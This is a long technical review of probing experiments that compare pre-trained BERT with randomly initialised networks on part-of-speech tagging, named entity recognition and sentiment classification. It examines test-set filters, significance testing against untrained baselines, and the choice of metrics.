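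On the English Web Treebank, GloVe is about 20 points above random BERT, and BERT is about 10 points above GloVe. This suggests that about two-thirds of the gap between random BERT and BERT on ordinary text comes from learning which words are alike, and about a third from using the sentence. The split is only rough, because GloVe is a different model, with 300 numbers per word and far more training text. Both parts count as effects of pre-training, since both are learned from unlabelled text, but only using the sentence helps to tag "Met" correctly in "The Met is closing soon".

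### What the filter leaves behind

The filter probably does not work as Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe. If it removed only words with a single tag in the training data, it could not remove 97 percent of the Penn Treebank test set, because Jurafsky and Martin find that such words make up 45 percent of the Wall Street Journal text.

A second filter gives another reason for doubt. It is meant to remove test items that a probe could get right from how often the word has each tag in the training data. It removes 42.9 percent of the English Web Treebank test set, while the first filter removes 89.7 percent. Words with only one tag are the easiest case, so the second filter should remove at least as much as the first. If it instead covers only words with several tags, the two shares should not add up to more than 100 percent, but they do. The filter's effect is in the expected direction, with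 a drop of 2.5 percent for BERT and 17.7 percent for random BERT.

The numbers make more sense if the first filter removes any test item whose combination of word and tag appears in the training data. It would then remove "back" as an adverb, even though "back" has other tags. Nearly every word in a Penn Treebank test file appears with the same tag somewhere in the 950,000 words of training text, so 97 percent is about what one would expect. The web text has a training set about a fifth the size and more unusual spellings, so a lower share is expected.

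On this reading, the remaining items are words that are absent from the probe's training data and words that appear there but never with the right tag, like "Met" in the earlier example. A table of usual tags is always wrong on the second kind. The filter therefore removes the benefit of memory for random BERT and also selects cases where memory gives the wrong answer. This means the 25.9 percent is not a reliable measure of random BERT's accuracy on new words in general, and the 54-point gap probably overstates the difference on them. The paper gives no majority baseline for the filtered words, so it is unclear how far 25.9 percent is above the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag.

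A linear probe on BERT's last layer correctly tags four out of five words for which memorizing tags is useless or misleading. It must get that information from the context, from the word's similarity to other words or from its spelling, and the scores do not separate these sources.

*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* found a much smaller gap of 23 points, although it also tested only unfamiliar words. Most of the difference is probably due to the tasks. Word endings often reveal case or tense even to a probe on random vectors, but an English noun often has no ending that distinguishes it from a verb. The multilingual study's selection of test items also did not favor, even by accident, items that contradicted what the probe had learned.

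Researchers still worry that probes on newer models memorise words. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) probes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Probes for single tags do well on most categories. To check for memorising, the study reruns the probe with a random tag for each word, as Voita and Titov did with ELMo. Its baselines include the model's input embeddings and the activations of layer 30. Both come from a trained model, so comparing against them does not isolate the contribution of pre-training as comparing against a copy with random weights would.

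### A test against 100 untrained networks

Ray Choudhury and Kalra's gaps are far too large to come from chance differences between random networks, but smaller gaps might. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, treats the question as a significance test. The researcher probes the trained network and then repeats the whole procedure on B copies with different random weights. The p-value is

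p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If pre-training made no difference, the trained network would be just one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1 in B + 1. The formula adds 1 to the count because the trained network is itself a member of the pool. Without that 1, a network that ranked above all the others would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

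With 100 random networks (B = 100), the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A layer passes the usual 5 percent threshold if no more than four random networks match it, since four matches give a p-value of 5/101, or about 0.0495, and five give 6/101, or about 0.0594.

The part-of-speech experiment uses 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003 and the uncased version of BERT-base. For each layer, one logistic regression probe predicts the tags of all the words. Ten-fold cross-validation trains the probe on 450 sentences and tests it on the other 50, rotating the test set so that each sentence is tested once. The experiment repeats this procedure on 100 re-initialised BERTs.

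Accuracy on the trained network is highest in the middle layers. Only those layers significantly outperform the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they outperform the majority baseline. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. A linear probe can already extract much of that information from the token embeddings, and the random layers preserve it, so an early or late layer can contain plenty of it without significantly outperforming the random networks.

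Testing twelve layers makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests and would require p to be below about 0.0042. No layer could reach that with 100 random networks, however large its lead, and the experiment would need at least 239. The result for the middle layers is still credible because Liu and colleagues independently found that the best transformer layer for a task is usually near the middle.

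### The disagreement over the last layer

The two studies seem to conflict. BERT's last layer is not significantly better than random networks at part-of-speech tagging in the *Dead Salmons* experiment, but it leads by 54 points on filtered words in Ray Choudhury and Kalra's.

The Dead Salmons experiment keeps all the words, including those a probe can memorise, so its result should be compared with the 31-point gap on the full test set. Because that gap is still large, filtering is only part of the explanation.

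The choice of statistic explains even less. A p-value shows whether the trained network ranks above the random ones, but not by how much, so leads of 1 point and 50 points could both give 0.0099. That hides the size of a lead, but it doesn't make a layer with a big lead fail. At the 5 percent threshold, a layer fails only if five or more of the 100 random networks do at least as well, which means the accuracies really were close.

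The small sample could narrow or widen the gap between BERT and the untrained network. Five hundred CoNLL-2003 sentences contain roughly 7,000 words, about a thirtieth of the English Web Treebank's training set. With so few different words to learn, a linear probe on random vectors can memorise a much larger share of them. But more of the test words will be new to it, which is why Zhang and Bowman saw a wider gap when they reduced their training data. If the automatic tagger behind the CoNLL-2003 tags tended to choose a word's usual tag in doubtful cases, the labels would also favour a probe that memorises.

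The most likely explanation is that the baselines differ. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomise everything, including the embeddings. The Dead Salmons paper describes its BERT copies as re-initialised but doesn't specify whether that includes the embeddings. In its experiment on place names, it randomises the layers and keeps the trained embeddings. If it did the same here, the random networks started from word vectors that already grouped similar words together, as GloVe's do. GloVe's scores suggest that such vectors alone put a probe within 6 to 11 points of BERT, and a modest drop in BERT's score in its later layers could remove much of that difference.

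Related models show evidence of such a loss. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) compares layers' scores on individual tags in a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT. Scores for closed classes such as determiners rise over the first six layers and then stay level. Scores for nouns, adjectives and adverbs fall in the later layers, and adjectives and adverbs become hard to tell apart. Verb scores keep improving through more layers than noun scores do.

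Running the 100-network test on Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filtered words, once with trained embeddings and once with random ones, would show whether the baseline is responsible. It would also be close to the contrast the Dead Salmons paper recommends, which uses a task whose labels a linear probe cannot predict from the tokens alone.

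## Named entities

A part-of-speech tagger labels words one at a time, but recognising names also means deciding where each name starts and ends. In "the match between Real Madrid and Barcelona", a system has to treat "Real Madrid" as one name and then identify it as a football club, not a city. Researchers use three scores for entity recognition, and only one covers both steps.

### Three scores for one task

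Token accuracy is the share of tokens with the right label, where O (outside any name) counts as a label like any other. Whole-entity F1 gives credit only for a complete name with the right type. Suppose a probe labels "Madrid" and "Barcelona" as organisations but labels "Real" as O. In the five words "between Real Madrid and Barcelona", four labels are right, so token accuracy is 80 percent. But of the two entities the probe proposed, only "Barcelona" is correct, and it found only one of the two real ones. Precision P and recall R are both 50 percent, and so is

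F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In edge probing, the probe does not have to find the names. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, give it the span "Real Madrid" and ask only for its type. They warn that the scores are not comparable with those of systems that must also find the entities. If every span has one right label and the probe gives one answer, each mistake counts as one false positive and one false negative, so F1 equals accuracy.

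F1 scores for tokens and whole entities differ more when names are longer. *Named Entity Recognition without Labelled Data* (2020) reports both scores for a system trained on OntoNotes and tested on CoNLL-2003. For persons, F1 was 84.2 percent on tokens and 76.4 percent on whole entities. For locations, it was 78.8 and 78.2 percent. This is probably because people usually appear with a first name and a surname, while most places have one-word names.

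### A probe that finds no names

The CoNLL-2003 test set has 46,435 tokens, of which 8,112 belong to names, according to *Dependency-Aware Named Entity Recognition with Relative and Global Attentions* (2019). A program that labels every token O, the tag for tokens outside names, is therefore right on 82.5 percent of tokens but has an F1 of zero.

A linear probe on random BERT does hardly any better than the program that always answers O. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report 54.26 percent accuracy on their filtered test set, a relative drop of 34.47 percent from the full set, so its accuracy on the full set was 54.26 / 0.6553, or about 82.8 percent. That is only about 125 more correct tokens than the program gets. Random RoBERTa comes to 82.6 percent. The probe may have learned little except that most words aren't names, so these accuracies alone don't show that an untrained network contains a lot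 of information about names.

The same calculation gives 96.8 percent for pre-trained BERT, 14 points more than for random BERT. The lead for part-of-speech tags on the English Web Treebank is larger, at 31 points. But on named entities even a perfect probe could beat the always-O program by only 17.5 points, and pre-trained BERT gains about four-fifths of that.

Liu and colleagues report a score of 82.7 on entity recognition for the best layer of pre-trained BERT, almost the same as random BERT's accuracy. That score is almost certainly F1, because a token accuracy of 82.7 would be no better than that of a program that finds no names. An F1 of 82.7 means that a linear probe reading one token at a time recovers most of the names.

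Accuracy is even less informative where names are rarer. *Focusing on Potential Named Entities During Active Label Acquisition* (2021) compares three common datasets, of which CoNLL-2003 has the highest share of entity tokens, at 17 percent. In a collection of texts annotated for disease names, the share is 8 percent, so labeling every token O would be 92 percent accurate.

### Why the two random scores differ

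Ray Choudhury and Kalra also test entity types on OntoNotes, again after removing items that a probe could label from memory. The scores for all items in the table were calculated from their filtered scores and drops.

| Dataset, linear probe | BERT, all items (%) | Random BERT, all items (%) | BERT, filtered (%) | Random BERT, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
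| OntoNotes | 92.9 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 35.8 |

BERT scores 88.0 percent on both filtered sets, but its lead over the random network is 34 points on CoNLL-2003 and 52 on OntoNotes. The lead is larger on OntoNotes because the random network scores lower there, mostly because the task is set up differently in the two datasets.

Every token in CoNLL-2003 is a test item, including tokens outside names, which are labelled O. The filter leaves about 6,100 tokens, probably including many unfamiliar ordinary words and numbers whose correct label is O. Random BERT and random RoBERTa score 54.3 and 54.4 percent on these tokens. We would expect such similar scores if both probes nearly always predicted O and slightly more than half of these tokens were outside names, but the paper doesn't give that share.

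In OntoNotes each item is a span that annotators have marked as an entity, so O is never right. The probe has to choose among 18 types, including dates, sums of money and works of art, and none of them covers as many items as O does when every token is labelled. A probe on random BERT can still label some new spans correctly because they contain words that appeared in its training data. For example, if it was trained on other spans containing "percent" or "Tuesday", it could label "14 percent" or "last Tuesday" without using the rest of the sentence.

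The OntoNotes result is therefore better evidence of what pre-training contributes to classifying entity types. It does not measure how well the names can be found, because the annotators have already marked them.

### Larger probes and smaller gaps

*Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) tests named entities and part-of-speech tags with the same kind of probe, both on OntoNotes. On entities, the pre-trained model scores 95.9 and a randomly initialised one scores 73.2, a gap of about 23 points. On part-of-speech tags, the scores are 97.9 and 69.9, a gap of 28 points.

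These scores come from a nonlinear probe. It learns a weighted mixture of all twelve layers, reduces the vectors to 256 numbers, combines the tokens of a span with a small attention step, and passes the result through a classifier with a hidden layer. It also receives the correct spans. Samuel and colleagues don't name their metric, but they follow the design of Tenney and colleagues, who use micro-averaged F1. This metric pools all labels before computing the score.

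The pre-trained model, labelled "BERT (100M subset)" in the table of detailed results, appears to be LTG-BERT rather than Google's original BERT of 2018. Samuel and colleagues trained LTG-BERT, a modified design of similar size, on 100 million words of Wikipedia and books. The pre-trained model's average over five tasks, 95.3, matches the score the paper reports elsewhere for LTG-BERT, while the original BERT averages 93.8 in the same evaluation. Tenney and colleagues tested the original BERT-base on entities with a similar probe, and it scored 96.2.

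As with part-of-speech tags, a more powerful probe seems to narrow the gap.

| Probe on OntoNotes entities | Pre-trained | Random | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer (Ray Choudhury and Kalra) | 92.9 | 50.7 | 42 |
| One hidden layer, last layer (Ray Choudhury and Kalra) | 89.3 | 59.7 | 30 |
| One hidden layer, all layers (Samuel and colleagues) | 95.9 | 73.2 | 23 |

The first two rows use the same network, so the probe alone accounts for the gap between BERT and random BERT shrinking from 42 points to 30. About 9 of those 12 points come from a higher score on random BERT. The rest come from a lower score on BERT itself, perhaps because three passes through the data were too few to train the larger probe well. The last row also uses different pre-trained and random models, so it can only be compared roughly with the others.

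### Learned word vectors and the rest of the sentence

A pre-trained network could label "Disney" as an organisation because its vector for that word resembles those of other companies, or because the surrounding words describe a company. Tenney and colleagues separate these two explanations by running their probe on BERT's learned embeddings alone, before any layer has mixed in the context. The probe scores 90.9 on entities, compared with 96.2 when it uses all the layers.

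Compared with the random model's 73.2, these figures suggest that learned embeddings account for roughly 18 of the 23 points in the gap and context for about 5. The same calculation for part-of-speech tags gives about 19 points for embeddings and 8 for context, close to the earlier GloVe-based estimate of two-thirds and one-third. Context seems to contribute a smaller share for entities, perhaps because a name's type changes less often than a common word's part of speech.

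The 18 points could be a misleading measure of knowledge about names, because the random model has LTG-BERT's architecture instead of BERT's and its random layers may obscure some of the word identity in its embeddings.

Some of what context contributes also requires no understanding of the sentence. Tenney and colleagues gave their embedding probes a list of the words in the sentence, without their order. On entity types, this recovered between 20 and 50 percent of the full networks' advantage, depending on the model. For example, a name is more likely to be a company if "shares" and "profit" occur somewhere in the sentence.

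More recent work suggests that a name's vector can identify a particular entity as well as its type. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes to predict which entity a mention refers to, which is harder than predicting whether "Washington" is a person or a place. The probes reach an F1 of about 0.9 and score best in the early layers of models such as Llama-2 7B, which generates text and is much larger than BERT.

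### Replacing the names

If a name carries no information, a system has to rely on the context. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* by replacing names with random strings of words and retraining the system on the altered text. In one version, they replaced every occurrence of "Putin" with "the united", so the system could still memorise the replacement. In the other, they gave each occurrence a different string, so a test sentence might use "which girl" as the name of someone facing re-election.

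The experiment used ACE2005, a dataset that marks names as well as descriptions and pronouns that refer to an entity. CoNLL-2003 would not have worked because it labels "Putin" but not "the president" in the same position, and a system that cannot see the name cannot tell which of the two is there.

| Entity type | Original text (F1) | Same string for each name (F1) | New string for each mention (F1) |
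|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 86.3 | 73.4 | 61.8 |
| Organisations | 76.5 | 44.3 | 39.4 |
| Countries, cities and similar | 80.9 | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| Weapons | 74.7 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| All seven types | 81.8 | 62.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone is a fairly good guide to persons, who appear in phrases such as "faces re-election", but a poor guide to weapons. The overall fall of 30 points does not measure stored knowledge of names, because the random strings also removed familiar patterns, such as a first name followed by a surname, and made it harder to see where a mention ends. Both changes lower F1 on whole mentions.

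Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned their model, BERT-large, so it could learn to use contextual cues that a linear probe could not extract from the frozen vectors. The same test with a linear probe on frozen BERT would probably give lower scores in the last column, and comparing them with scores from a copy with random weights would show how much pre-training contributed.

In their experiments, the system found 46.7 percent of the test mentions that were absent from its training data when the training text repeated the same replacement strings, and 54.0 percent when no string was repeated. Repetition evidently led the system to memorise names and learn less from context. A probe trained on ordinary news text can also fit its training data by memorising names, so its score may understate how much contextual information BERT's vectors contain.

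*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020) instead hides the name at test time by replacing it with a vocabulary entry that BERT never used. This BERT was also fine-tuned, but on text with the names visible, so it was not trained to handle hidden names. The researchers first tried to split BERT's vectors into a part for the word and a part for its context, but that did not work well.

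Standard test sets show little of the benefit of context. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, trained recognisers on CoNLL-2003 and found that adding context from a language model gave a relative increase in F1 of at most 1.2 percent on CoNLL-2003 itself, but up to 13 percent on WNUT, a dataset from a different domain. The benefit was greatest for names absent from the training data. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) likewise found that the pre-trained language models ELMo and Flair helped with unseen names but did not significantly help with familiar ones.

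Some of the CoNLL-2003 test set provides barely any context. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) found that the test set's 231 articles include many sports results laid out as tables. One page of betting odds contains 59 names. Because the dataset treats each line as a sentence, a system's input may be little more than a team's name and a score.

### Finding where a name ends

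Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, measured name boundaries and entity types separately in GPT-type models, which generate text from left to right. They mainly used GPT-2 XL, with its weights frozen. One probe takes a single token's vector and predicts whether the token begins a name, continues one or lies outside any name, along with the entity type. A second probe detects name spans from the attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention weights for every pair of tokens. Both probes have a hidden layer, so neither is linear.

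| Information used, GPT-2 XL | CoNLL-2003 (F1) | OntoNotes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's vector alone | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Also whether neighbouring tokens belong together | 87.3 | 72.0 |
| Also where whole spans begin and end | 90.5 | 79.4 |
| Type only, with the correct spans given | 95.5 | 92.7 |

The first three rows come from the validation sets, which the researchers used to choose among methods. On the test sets, the method in the third row scored 85.1 and 79.3. When the spans are given, the vector of a name's last token alone is enough for a good guess at the name's type. The low scores in the first row therefore come mostly from the difficulty of grouping tokens into complete names.

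Part of that difficulty is specific to models that read from left to right. At "York" in "New York Film Festival", GPT-2 has not yet processed "Film Festival", so the probe reasonably predicts a place. It later predicts an event, which splits the name into two wrong entities. The span method fixes this by giving the whole name the type predicted at its last token. It also looks one token past the end, since nothing at "York" shows that the name continues. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, which may help explain why even a linear probe on single tokens reached 82.7 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

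Finding where names begin and end is also harder than classifying them on other datasets. On BC5CDR, where the only types are diseases and chemicals, GPT-2 XL's probes score 98.9 on types when given the spans, but 75.1 when they also have to find the names. On WNUT2017, a collection of new and emerging names, they score 61.1 and 35.4. The much lower score on types for WNUT2017 is expected if the probes normally benefit from what the model learned about familiar names, though the texts and categories also differ.

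Results from BERT hint at the same split. Google's researchers recommended the version that keeps capital letters for recognising entities, but Tenney and colleagues found that using this version made no difference when the model was already told where the names were. Capital letters apparently help a system find a name more than classify it.

The vectors can contain information about boundaries even when single tokens give low scores. *ToMMeR* (2025) trains a small probe on the early layers of frozen language models to find mentions of any type, and reports that it works on datasets with different annotation schemes without retraining. Popovič and Färber trained their probes on the categories of one dataset at a time, so some of the difficulty they found may come from each dataset's own rules about what counts as a name, which a model could not have learned from unlabelled text.

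## Sentiment

A sentiment probe gives one label to a whole text, so it doesn't have to find where a phrase starts or ends. Mean pooling keeps a rough record of the words in a text, even when their vectors are random. That record is enough to classify many film reviews, because people who dislike a film tend to use words such as "dull" and "tedious". Untrained networks are therefore strong baselines for sentiment, and in one direct test pre-trained BERT did not significantly beat them.

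### Adding up word scores

A linear probe on mean-pooled layer-0 vectors in effect gives each word a score, averages the scores, and predicts a favourable review if the average is above zero. For example, it might learn a score of +2 for "funny", −3 for "dull", −1 for "not" (perhaps because complaints contain it more often) and 0 for every other word.

| Text | Average score | Probe's label | Right label |
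|---|---|---|---|
| The film is funny | 2/4 = 0.5 | positive | positive |
| The film is dull | −3/4 = −0.75 | negative | negative |
| The film is not funny | (−1 + 2)/5 = 0.2 | positive | negative |
| The film is not dull | (−1 − 3)/5 = −0.8 | negative | positive |

Lowering the score of "not" to −3 would fix the third text but push the fourth text's score further in the wrong direction. No set of scores gets all four right. The first two texts differ only in one word, so the probe can label both correctly only if "funny" scores higher than "dull". The last two differ in the same word, but labeling both correctly requires "dull" to score higher. The position vectors don't help, because the two texts in each pair have the same length.

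Contrast causes a similar problem. "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" sounds like a complaint, while "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" sounds more like a recommendation. Both contain the same words, so the probe must give them the same label.

These failures matter more in single sentences, which may contain only one opinion, than in long reviews, where a dozen plain adjectives outweigh one negated adjective.

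With random vectors, the probe also has to learn each word's score separately. A word that occurs in one sentence out of 500 will appear in about two of 900 training sentences, and has a one-in-six chance of appearing in none. Pre-training can help, as it does with rare nouns, by giving "dull" and "tedious" similar vectors. But "funny" fits into many of the same sentences as "dull", so words with opposite sentiment may have similar vectors too.

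### How much the words reveal

In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) trained a linear classifier on word counts for SST-3, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with a third, neutral label. It scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.59, compared with 0.33 for random guessing and 0.71 for fine-tuned BERT. The classifier therefore achieved about two-thirds of fine-tuned BERT's lead over guessing, a larger share than on any of the other three sentence-classification tasks in the study.

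The training data contains 159,000 examples, including short phrases with their own labels, so a classifier that counts words can learn the sentiment of some words almost directly.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for a current language model. It trains linear probes to recognise which of ten emotions a description expresses, so guessing is right 10 percent of the time. A classifier that uses word counts, with extra weight for rarer words, scores 54.6 percent. A probe on the model's trained input embeddings scores almost the same, 54.5 percent, and a probe on the best layer scores 63.6 percent. About five-sixths of the best layer's lead over guessing can therefore be achieved without context. Learned word vectors also had no advantage over word counts in this test, though a count vector has many more entries than an embedding, which makes it easier to distinguish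 the words.

### The IMDb experiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with untrained networks on 1,000 sentences from IMDb. It averages the token vectors in each layer of the uncased BERT-base and trains one linear probe per layer to distinguish positive from negative sentences. It uses ten-fold cross-validation, so each probe trains on 900 sentences in each fold. The significance test is the same as for part-of-speech tags, again with 100 re-initialised copies of BERT.

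Every pre-trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the untrained networks at the 5 percent threshold, meaning that at least five of the 100 untrained networks matched or beat BERT at each layer. The effect size, which compares BERT's lead with the spread of the untrained scores, rose in the later layers.

The same paper includes a smaller demonstration with a single untrained BERT and 300 IMDb sentences. A probe again scores above chance. The paper also tests whether sentiment correlates with the main directions in which the pooled vectors vary, and some correlations are significant at the 5 percent level. These correlations mean little, because about one in 20 such tests will reach that level by chance and the paper deliberately does not correct for this. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because an untrained network does preserve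 information about the words.

The untrained networks in the main experiment probably had random embeddings as well as random layers, because the experiment reuses the set-up of the smaller demonstration, whose network the paper describes as fully randomised. The part-of-speech experiment follows the same procedure, so trained embeddings may not explain the small gap there between the pre-trained and untrained networks.

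### A missing difference or a missed one

BERT's lead was too small to distinguish from the variation among untrained networks, but the test does not show that the lead was zero. If the untrained networks averaged 65 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, about nine of the 100 would score 69 percent or more, so a BERT layer at 69 percent would fail the test despite a 4-point lead. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same layer would pass easily.

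The small number of sentences adds noise. An accuracy of 70 percent measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With only 900 training sentences, a probe can probably fit its training set perfectly on either network. Its accuracy on new sentences depends heavily on how the researcher limits the size of its weights, as Gao and colleagues found. A weight limit that suits random vectors better than BERT's could hide a gap of a few points.

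However, the small training set should also have helped BERT, since the gap in Zhang and Bowman's experiments widened when they gave the probe less data. This makes the IMDb result surprising, and the amount of training data doesn't fully explain it.

The labels could narrow the gap between BERT and the untrained networks. IMDb's ratings apply to whole reviews, but the paper calls its texts sentences. If each text is one sentence with its review's label, many will express no opinion, such as "My brother and I saw this on a Friday", or an opinion that contradicts the rating. Such texts limit how well any probe can do, which brings the networks' scores closer together. If the texts are whole reviews instead, each contains many opinion words, and averaging their representations favours a network that only preserves word identity.

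The rise in the later layers suggests that BERT may have a small real advantage there. A single test could check this by averaging each network's accuracy over its last four layers and ranking BERT's average among the 100 others. The test would need new sentences, because the choice of layers is based on results from the existing ones. Averaging would also help less than it would with four independent measurements, since neighbouring layers contain much of the same information.

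### Frozen BERT with more training data

Linear probes on frozen BERT do quite well on SST-2, which has a large training set. Mialon, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Trainable Optimal Transport Embedding for Feature Aggregation*, trained a linear classifier on BERT's vectors. Its accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was 85.3 percent with mean pooling and 84.6 percent with the CLS vector. Also updating BERT's own weights raised accuracy to 90.8 and 90.3 percent, respectively.

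The choice of pooling makes little difference for pre-trained BERT here, but it would probably matter more for an untrained copy. The CLS token is the same in every input, so its vector gets information about the other words only through attention. In an untrained network, that information is an average added to a large constant. Using CLS vectors for both networks would therefore tend to widen the gap in probe accuracy between them, and part of the increase would come from the choice of vector rather than from what BERT learned about sentiment.

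Mean pooling also loses some usable information. Mialon and colleagues instead combined the vectors by grouping similar tokens and keeping the groups separate. This method reached 86.8 percent without changing BERT, although it gave the classifier many more input values.

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, froze different numbers of layers and fine-tuned the rest. The table gives their SST-2 accuracies, averaged over five runs.

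| Network | All layers fine-tuned (%) | All layers frozen (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.7 | 84.9 | 7.8 |
| BERT-large | 93.4 | 87.8 | 5.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.3 | 80.2 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.1 | 79.2 | 15.9 |

The classifier on top of the frozen layers is larger than a linear probe. For BERT-base it has about 600,000 trainable parameters, compared with 1,538 for a linear probe with two labels. The difference is roughly the size of one additional layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. The classifier scored about the same as the linear classifier of Mialon and colleagues, so the additional layer seems to have improved the score little. Lee and colleagues trained it with settings chosen for fine-tuning the whole network, with three passes through the data and very small steps, which may have lowered its score.

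RoBERTa does better than BERT when fine-tuned but worse when frozen. A frozen network's score therefore shows how easily a classifier can use its vectors as they are, but poorly predicts how useful the network would be after more training. One possible reason for RoBERTa's low frozen scores is that it was pre-trained without next-sentence prediction, a task for which BERT uses the first token's vector. This would matter if the classifier reads that vector, as is usual.

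Fine-tuning only the last three layers of BERT-base, with the first nine frozen, recovers most of the sentiment accuracy lost by freezing the whole network and reaches 90.8 percent. Freezing the whole network lowers accuracy more on MultiNLI, by about 28 points, so sentiment is much easier to read from the frozen vectors than inference is.

None of these scores can be compared with an untrained network's score on the same data. The IMDb experiment suggests that comparing a score of 85 percent with guessing, which gets about half the labels right, can be misleading.

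The two sets of results are compatible. If BERT had scored 85 percent on the IMDb sentences, at least five untrained networks would have had to do the same with 900 training examples. That is unlikely, so BERT probably scored well below 85. Having less training data could explain part of the shortfall. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the accuracy of the emotion probes fell from 63.6 to 58.7 percent when they were trained on 800 examples instead of 3,200. A loss of this size would leave BERT near 80 percent, so noisy labels or a poorly tuned probe would have to account for the rest.

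### A peak at the second layer

Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on each layer of frozen BERT. On SST-3 the score was highest at layer 2, which seems to conflict with the IMDb results, where scores rose in later layers.

The conflict may not be real, because the SST-3 curve comes from a study of scrambled English and may describe scrambled text. The scrambling replaces each word in the dataset with another of similar frequency, so "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" becomes "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". Each word always gets the same replacement, so a classifier can still learn which words go with which labels, but what BERT learned about the words' meanings is misleading.

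If the curve is for scrambled text, an early peak is what we would expect from a classifier that only looks up each word's sentiment. The classifier reads the CLS vector, which needs at least one layer of attention to collect information from the other words. Later layers mainly make the individual words harder to identify. The peak would then show where BERT best preserves word identity, not where sentiment is easiest to read in normal English.

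### Random encoders on trained word vectors

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) asked how much a sentence encoder's training adds to good word vectors. They passed GloVe vectors through each of three kinds of random network and trained only a logistic regression classifier on the output. The first network multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the products. The second is a random LSTM. The third, an echo state network, is a random recurrent network whose settings make the influence of earlier words fade gradually.

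They compared these with two trained encoders. SkipThought trained for about a month to predict the sentences before and after a given one. InferSent learned from labelled inference pairs. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 and on SICK-E, a dataset of sentence pairs with inference labels.

| Encoder | Trained? | SST-2 (%) | SICK-E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | no | 80.0 | 78.7 |
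| Random projection | no | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Random LSTM | no | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | no | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| SkipThought | yes | 82.9 | 79.5 |
| InferSent | yes | 83.5 | 84.1 |

On sentiment, the best random encoder is half a point behind InferSent and level with SkipThought. On inference, it is 3.6 points ahead of SkipThought and one point behind InferSent, even though InferSent was trained on labelled examples of much the same task. The comparison with SkipThought isn't quite fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors. The comparison with InferSent is fairer, because the version in the table has the same GloVe vectors, number of dimensions and classifier as the random encoders.

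The random encoders gain partly from size, because they produce 4,096 numbers per sentence, while the plain average has 300. Wieting and Kiela explain the gain with Cover's theorem, under which classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a non-linear mapping into more dimensions. A random matrix followed by averaging is linear, so the larger vector can help with separation only if the encoder also includes a non-linear step, such as setting negative numbers to zero or taking the maximum in each dimension instead of the average. Wieting and Kiela allowed both options.

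Because these encoders start from trained word vectors, they resemble the random-layers baseline, and a fully random network would probably do worse. Their results support the view that good word vectors provide most of the information a linear classifier needs for sentiment, but can't show how much of it would remain if the word vectors were random too.

The same study tested whether the encoders preserve word order, which matters for the sentences about superb acting and a dull plot. One test is to detect whether two clauses joined by a conjunction have been swapped. A plain average of GloVe vectors gets 53.8 percent, barely better than guessing, while the random LSTM gets 63.1 and InferSent 65.8. Another test is to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The average gets exactly 50 percent, the echo state network 62.9 and SkipThought 69.4.

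Random recurrent networks preserve some information about word order, but it hardly affects their sentiment scores. On SST-2, the random LSTM scored slightly lower than the random projection, which ignores order. The echo state network scored 1.2 points higher than the projection, though Wieting and Kiela think this is mainly because it had more settings to tune. Either word order affects the sentiment of few SST-2 sentences, or the order information is in a form that doesn't help a linear classifier recognise a negated or qualified opinion.

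### Matched and unmatched comparisons

Frozen BERT scores 85.3 percent on sentiment and the echo state network 83.0, but the 2.3-point gap is not a reliable measure of what BERT's pre-trained layers add. The two encoders start from different word vectors, and the studies use different classifiers and divide the data differently. The echo state network also produces 4,096 numbers per sentence, compared with BERT's 768. More dimensions usually raised accuracy for the random encoders, so the network would probably have scored lower with only 768.

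Of the studies above, only the IMDb experiment uses the same architecture, texts and probe for BERT and for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues also started BERTs from random weights, but they then trained all the weights on the labelled data, so those networks did not stay random. The comparison between InferSent and the random encoders is matched in most respects but doesn't involve BERT.

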